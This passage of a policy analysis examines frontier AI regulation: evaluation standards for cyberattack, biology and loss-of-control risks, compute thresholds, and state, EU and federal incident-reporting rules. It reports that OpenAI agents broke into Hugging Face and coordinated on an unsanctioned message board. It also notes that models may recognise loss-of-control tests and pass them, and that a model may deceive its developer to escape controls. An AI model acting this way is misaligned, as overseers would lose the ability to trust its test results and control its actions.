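**Any standard beats none.** A shared test of cyberattack skill has some commercial value, because businesses that buy AI models are also targets of attacks. A biology test would have less, because hardly any customer chooses a model for knowing less about viruses, and the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never dealt with the developer. Developers are likely to be among the first victims of a loss of control, since their most capable agents work on their own computers. But a developer that restricts those agents slows its own research while its rivals carry on.

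**Tested candidate.** AISI's hardest network distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, as a good test should, but it may not distinguish between next-generation models if they all succeed. Biology has quick tests of what models know, but trials of whether that knowledge helps are slow. Hong and colleagues published results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, when newer models were already available. There are many tests for loss of control, but a model could pass any of them by recognising that it is being tested.

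**Bearable switching.** Developers have nothing to protect like the 24 million black-and-white televisions of 1953, and changing to a new test mostly means running different software. The larger burden is delay. Thirty days of delay matters to a firm racing its rivals, but it is short compared with the seven years railroads had to fit couplers. A test for loss of control ought to come before a developer's own staff use a model widely, so the delay would also hold up research. Open-weight models are a special case, because a developer cannot withdraw one after a bad result.

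The condition that **the lever reaches all** firms holds only partly. The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including Meta, regardless of what it has signed. But it is harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download. It also doesn't easily reach models that a company uses only internally. The gap for internal models matters most for loss of control, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly running on an unreleased model. As with MAC, the firms that a rule reaches most easily may not be the ones that matter.

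**Acceptance by engineers.** Developers' staff already run tests of all three kinds, and several companies have joined voluntary schemes. But engineers can't accept a test they can't examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The FCC's unpublished scores for AM stereo caused similar trouble in 1980. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers.

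Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published cyberattack test would soon turn up in training data and a published biological test could help an attacker. An independent assessor with a security clearance would at least give developers a reason to believe the result, even though the test stayed secret.

**Checking and revising the rules.** A regulator can easily verify that a developer ran an evaluation, and a fine of 3% of turnover is large enough to deter skipping one. It is harder to verify that the developer tried its best to bring out the model's abilities. Outside evaluators can repeat a cyberattack test, and they can repeat a biological test with more effort. But a model that recognises loss-of-control tests may produce the same reassuring result for an outside evaluator as it did for the developer. All three kinds of test will need frequent revision, and a code of practice is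 easier to revise than a statute.

Evaluations of cyberattack risk come closest to meeting the conditions. The main gap is that governments outside Europe have no way to make developers comply. Private incentives are weakest for biology evaluations, so the case for a mandate is strongest there. No test for loss of control is good enough to write into law, but a law could still require developers to give evaluators access and to contain their agents during tests.

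### Private standards, public institutes or waiting

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for leaving AI standards to private bodies, which they consider better than the realistic alternatives, though not necessarily ideal. They argue that experts outside government know the technology best, that competing standards can coexist until the better ones emerge, and that firms need not wait for a regulator to update an outdated rule. They also think a regulator can't simply set a target and let firms decide how to meet it, as with air pollution, because AI's risks are not easily measured.

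Their hardest problem is that private standards are voluntary, and they concede that some AI standards impose costs on a firm without an immediate benefit. They answer that firms will comply to avoid heavier regulation, that courts may use a standard to judge negligence, and that the public would punish a firm that chose a conspicuously weak one.

The threat of regulation works when firms believe it, as it probably did for the national boiler code. The voluntary boiler and coupler standards of the 1880s came before that pressure was strong, and they changed little. The American president opposes new AI rules and his order disclaims mandatory licences, so developers have little reason to fear federal regulation. The EU and some US states are a more credible threat.

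Liability may be the better argument. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to adopt standards they can point to in court. This incentive is strongest for a break-in with an identifiable victim and weakest for a biological attack, which could bankrupt the developer before it had paid for more than a fraction of the harm.

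Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, would give government institutes such as AISI a central role because they have technical staff, public authority and links with one another, whereas the international standards bodies are slow and charge for copies of their standards. Fort proposes different kinds of standards for different groups of countries. Like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China on plans for responding to incidents, and a wider group on shared methods for interpreting what happens inside models.

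One danger in this, as the American order shows, is that officials may set a threshold and apply it in secret. Another, as the British experience shows, is that an institute without legal powers tests only what companies let it see. But neither is a reason to keep institutes out. Mueller and Yoo's private committees could write much of the technical content, and institutes could check it against real models, much as ASME and state inspectors shared the work on boilers.

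There is a historical case for waiting, since governments backed both the CBS colour and MAC television standards too early. Fort also uses maturity to judge whether a topic is ready for a standard, and cites an American government plan that listed interpretability among the subjects needing more basic research. A law that fixed a loss-of-control test today would probably reward models for recognising the test.

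Cyberattack evaluations show the risk of waiting for better methods. In April 2026 a model beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one. A government that had decided in April to wait would have had better methods only after models had gained the capability. Waiting also produces better methods only if evaluators can study the newest models, which in Britain and the United States requires the developers' permission. Following Paul David's advice to delay a choice and pay for information would therefore require a mandate to give evaluators access.

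## Do the conditions hold for reporting training compute and incidents?

Reporting how a model was trained, or what went wrong with it, costs a developer far less than running evaluations, because the developer usually has the information already. But that information may embarrass the developer, help its rivals or be used in a lawsuit. The United States required reports on large training runs for less than 15 months. By December 2026, the European Union required developers to notify the Commission about models trained in large runs. Three American states had passed incident-reporting laws, but only California's was in force.

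### How to count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Rules based on it also spare small firms, which can't afford the largest training runs. Through the early 2020s, models trained with more compute were also generally more capable.

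One way to calculate it starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for engineers to fix failures.

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in the number format commonly used for training. At full speed, the chips would perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. At 35% utilisation the total is about 1.3 × 10^26, and at 25% it is 0.96 × 10^26. The threshold in American laws is 10^26 operations, which this run crosses at 26% utilisation. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $216 million whatever the utilisation.

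The other method calculates compute from the model's parameters and training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a standard model performs about six operations per parameter in use. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

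The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin would cover the gap between the two utilisation figures in the example. The margin matters little for a run far above the threshold, but a developer close to it could choose the more convenient assumption.

### What counts as training

The formula does not settle which operations to include. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold for the compute used to train a model without saying whether later training counted. Later rules are clearer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens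 the behavior that scored well. Generating those attempts can take most of the compute, so leaving them out would miss a growing share of the total.

Synthetic data makes training compute harder to define. A developer can have a large model write the training material for a small one, which then picks up much of the large model's skill with far less training of its own. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention that compute.

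The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies another company's model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The American bill has no such rule, so on one reading a small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model, trained with 10^26 operations, would become a frontier developer.

None of these rules counts compute used after training. A model can often solve harder problems by reasoning longer or working with many copies of itself. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in 2026 could divide up an attack, and no figure for training compute would reflect that ability.

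### Does compute still track risk?

The link between compute and capability has weakened. DeepSeek-V3 rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's rules. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, partly because the company had shifted effort to reinforcement learning.

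Compute can still be a useful filter for deciding which developers to cover. Most companies that train the most dangerous models also run enormous training clusters, and a law that covers a developer because of one large model can apply to the rest of its work. But compute fails as a measure of how dangerous a particular model is. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by letting officials judge models by their capabilities, though developers can't tell in advance whether they will be covered.

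A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, one that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its threshold at least every two years and take such efficiency gains into account, but the department may only raise the threshold. This protects smaller firms as large runs become cheaper. However, only Congress could lower the threshold if dangerous capabilities became available below it.

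The bill adds a financial test for its heavier duties. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer could more easily use its choice of formula to understate the compute of one run than to understate its spending. But because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not count as large, though it would still have to report incidents.

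### A federal rule that lasted 15 months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), including planned ones. They also had to report the results of their safety tests, how they protected the models' parameters, and any very large computing clusters.

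In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The reporting rule had not lost out to a rival way of measuring compute, and developers had little equipment or software to replace. But the rule rested on one president's order, and his successor disagreed with it. The closest of the eight historical cases is the American car-charging programme, whose funding a new administration froze.

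The order's 10^26 threshold stayed in use after the order ended. California's legislature had already used it in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and the state laws and federal bills since then have used it too. The order gave legislators a focal point, which made it easy to agree on a threshold but did nothing to make developers report.

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing such risks, and may raise or lower the threshold. Developers must record the compute they used and supply the figure on request.

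The main American proposals would no longer require developers to report training compute. The FRONTIER Act's list of what developers must publish includes a model's languages, intended use and risk assessments, but not its compute, so a developer needs to know only whether it is above the compute threshold.

### Three state laws and the incident clock

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York use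 the same revenue test.

The laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to verify their claims.

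The table compares the incident rules with those in the EU and in two federal proposals. Both proposals come from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He wrote the June draft, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

| Rule | Time to report most incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
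| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) suggests that the June draft's penalties may be weaker than the states', because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But the draft's penalties could be stronger if a court treated a report 30 days late as a single violation of California's law. The developer would then owe at most $1 million in California and $30 million under the draft.

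Either sum is small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of revenue for a firm that earns $5 billion a year, while the EU's maximum fine for the same firm would be $150 million. If regulators discovered one in five hidden incidents, a $1 million fine would deter a developer from hiding an incident only if reporting it cost less than $200,000. A serious incident could easily cost the developer more than that in lost customers and lawsuits once reported.

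### What is a reportable incident?

Whether the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would have to be reported depends on how the law defines an incident. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The break-in might still qualify under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue at length over whether an unsanctioned message board meets that test. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, so it would cover the break-in much more clearly. The June draft also dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it left out deception, which the July bill restored.

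A broad definition also has a drawback, since it may overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in 2022 Congress ordered reporting of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. She expects the same dispute over how to define AI incidents and thinks the definition will matter more than the duty to report.

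The starting point for the reporting deadline matters almost as much. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer that monitors its agents closely will learn such facts sooner and more often, so the rule could slightly discourage monitoring. The bill counters this by requiring large developers to explain how they identify incidents and to submit summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from internal use.

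OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework calls for reports of incidents "involving deployed models". If that phrase excludes models a company uses only internally, it would leave a large gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly running on an unreleased model.

### The six conditions again

The ratings below describe the EU and California, where rules are already in force.

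| Condition | Compute | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any standard beats none | No. A firm gains nothing by reporting | Partly. Firms could learn from each other's incidents |
| 2. Tested candidate | Yes. Both methods of calculation work | Partly. California's rule is less than a year old |
| 3. Bearable switching | Yes. The work is mostly paperwork | Yes. The work is mostly paperwork |
| 4. Lever reaches all | Partly. Foreign developers are harder to reach | Partly. Open-weight models escape |
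| 5. Engineers accept | Partly. They accept the arithmetic but doubt that it measures danger | Partly. Developers accept the duty but not one definition |
| 6. Can check and revise | Partly. Records of chip use allow a rough check | Partly. A purely internal incident is easy to hide |

Compute reporting meets the technical conditions better than any evaluation except cyberattack tests, yet it is the requirement that the United States dropped. It is weakest on the first condition, because a developer that discloses its compute gives rivals a hint of its plans and gains nothing in return, even if every rival does the same. Demand for a rule therefore has to come from governments that want warning of what is coming.

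Incident reports could benefit developers more. A firm that learned how another company's agents had escaped could fix the same weakness in its own systems. The current rules give developers little of this information because reports go to officials in confidence. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department give Congress and the President only anonymous totals, once a year from 2028. With about five frontier developers, these totals may be too coarse to teach anyone much, and more detail could identify the company.

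A count of incidents would still be useful, as it was for the 1893 coupler law. AI incidents would be harder to count than the brakemen's deaths that railroads reported to an agency, because there is no agreed definition of a model's loss of control.

Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with it, and so cannot report the incidents that result. Khan calls this a hole in OpenAI's proposal, and every rule in the table has the same problem. A harmed company could report the incident itself, and the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public do so.

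### Was there ever a deadlock?

The dispute over reporting training compute was about whether governments should ask for it at all, and there was no deadlock over technical standards. Firms did not campaign for rival units or formulas, and the two thresholds do not conflict, since a model above 10^26 operations is also above 10^25. A regulator can settle the open questions in guidelines, as the Commission did, including whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

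Incident reporting is closer to a deadlock. Three states and OpenAI accept some duty to report, and both of Obernolte's texts include one, but they differ on what triggers it. This is still mainly the bargaining problem that Fearon described, in which parties agree that a rule should exist but each prefers the version that burdens it least. A developer would have an interest in a narrow definition even after every rival had accepted a broad one.

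### Replacing the state laws

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came before any state had enacted one for frontier models. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing many kinds of state AI law. Its supporters cut the ban to five years, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

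The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for barring states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and rules on how people use AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI (2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept overriding state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model.

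The line between development and use is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public, but might not if it requires the company to change how it trains the model.

OpenAI calls the approach in its blueprint "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the common core of the three state laws, then bar states from regulating the same risks. The blueprint would also require federal testing before release, but the testers could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Khan reports that eight days later Anthropic proposed testing that would let the government block or reverse a deployment. Both companies want a national rule, but they disagree about what it should contain.

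The prospects in Congress are unclear. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July 2026, the day Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the conservative representative Chip Roy calling a federal override a "non-starter". Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences among states.

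### Are these the railway laws over again?

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Railroad managers and boiler makers would have recognised this argument. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's law adds to such a patchwork.

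However, the three laws are much more alike than the old boiler rules were. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and the annual outside audit that only Illinois requires doesn't conflict with any rule elsewhere. Following the strictest law on each point takes extra filings but doesn't require a different model for each state.

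So conflict among state laws probably isn't the main reason developers want a national rule. They may reasonably fear that the next ten states will copy California less closely, and a developer that releases a model nationwide cannot easily keep it out of one state. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so these laws already affect every large developer. The 2025 moratorium suggests another motive, since it would have removed state rules without replacing them with anything comparable.

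The boiler case also suggests that uniformity does not need Congress. States adopted the same private code one by one, and their inspectors agreed to recognise each other's work. States have started to do something similar with the three AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the states have already in effect created a national framework. The next step would be for states to accept a single incident report and a single audit. This depends on states continuing to copy each other, which they are not obliged to do.

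### When one rule is weaker than three

The June draft would have been weaker than the state laws in some respects. It gave developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with three days in New York and Illinois, and exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. It also left out the registers of developers' ownership that New York and Illinois require. But it would have been stronger in requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor, who would report every six months and judge both whether the company had followed its own plan and whether its safety measures were adequate.

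The July bill fixed some of the weaknesses by shortening the deadline to 72 hours, adding a register and removing the revenue test for basic duties. But it required licensed auditors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit against their own plan.

The auditors' incentives also changed between the June draft and the July bill. Under the June draft, auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Boiler insurers had the opposite incentive because they paid for explosions. The July bill requires the department to revoke an auditor's licence if the models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer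 failed to act. Losing a licence is a real penalty, but it comes after the harm and does not compensate anyone.

Timing could weaken even a well-written federal rule. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws at once, while the federal tests, auditors and definitions that would replace them may take years to put in place. Developers would face neither set of rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal system was running. It could also set a minimum and let states require more, as the European charging rules require "at least" one type of plug. For incident reports, this would add little work for developers as long as each stricter state rule included everything the looser ones required, because a developer could meet all of them by following the strictest.
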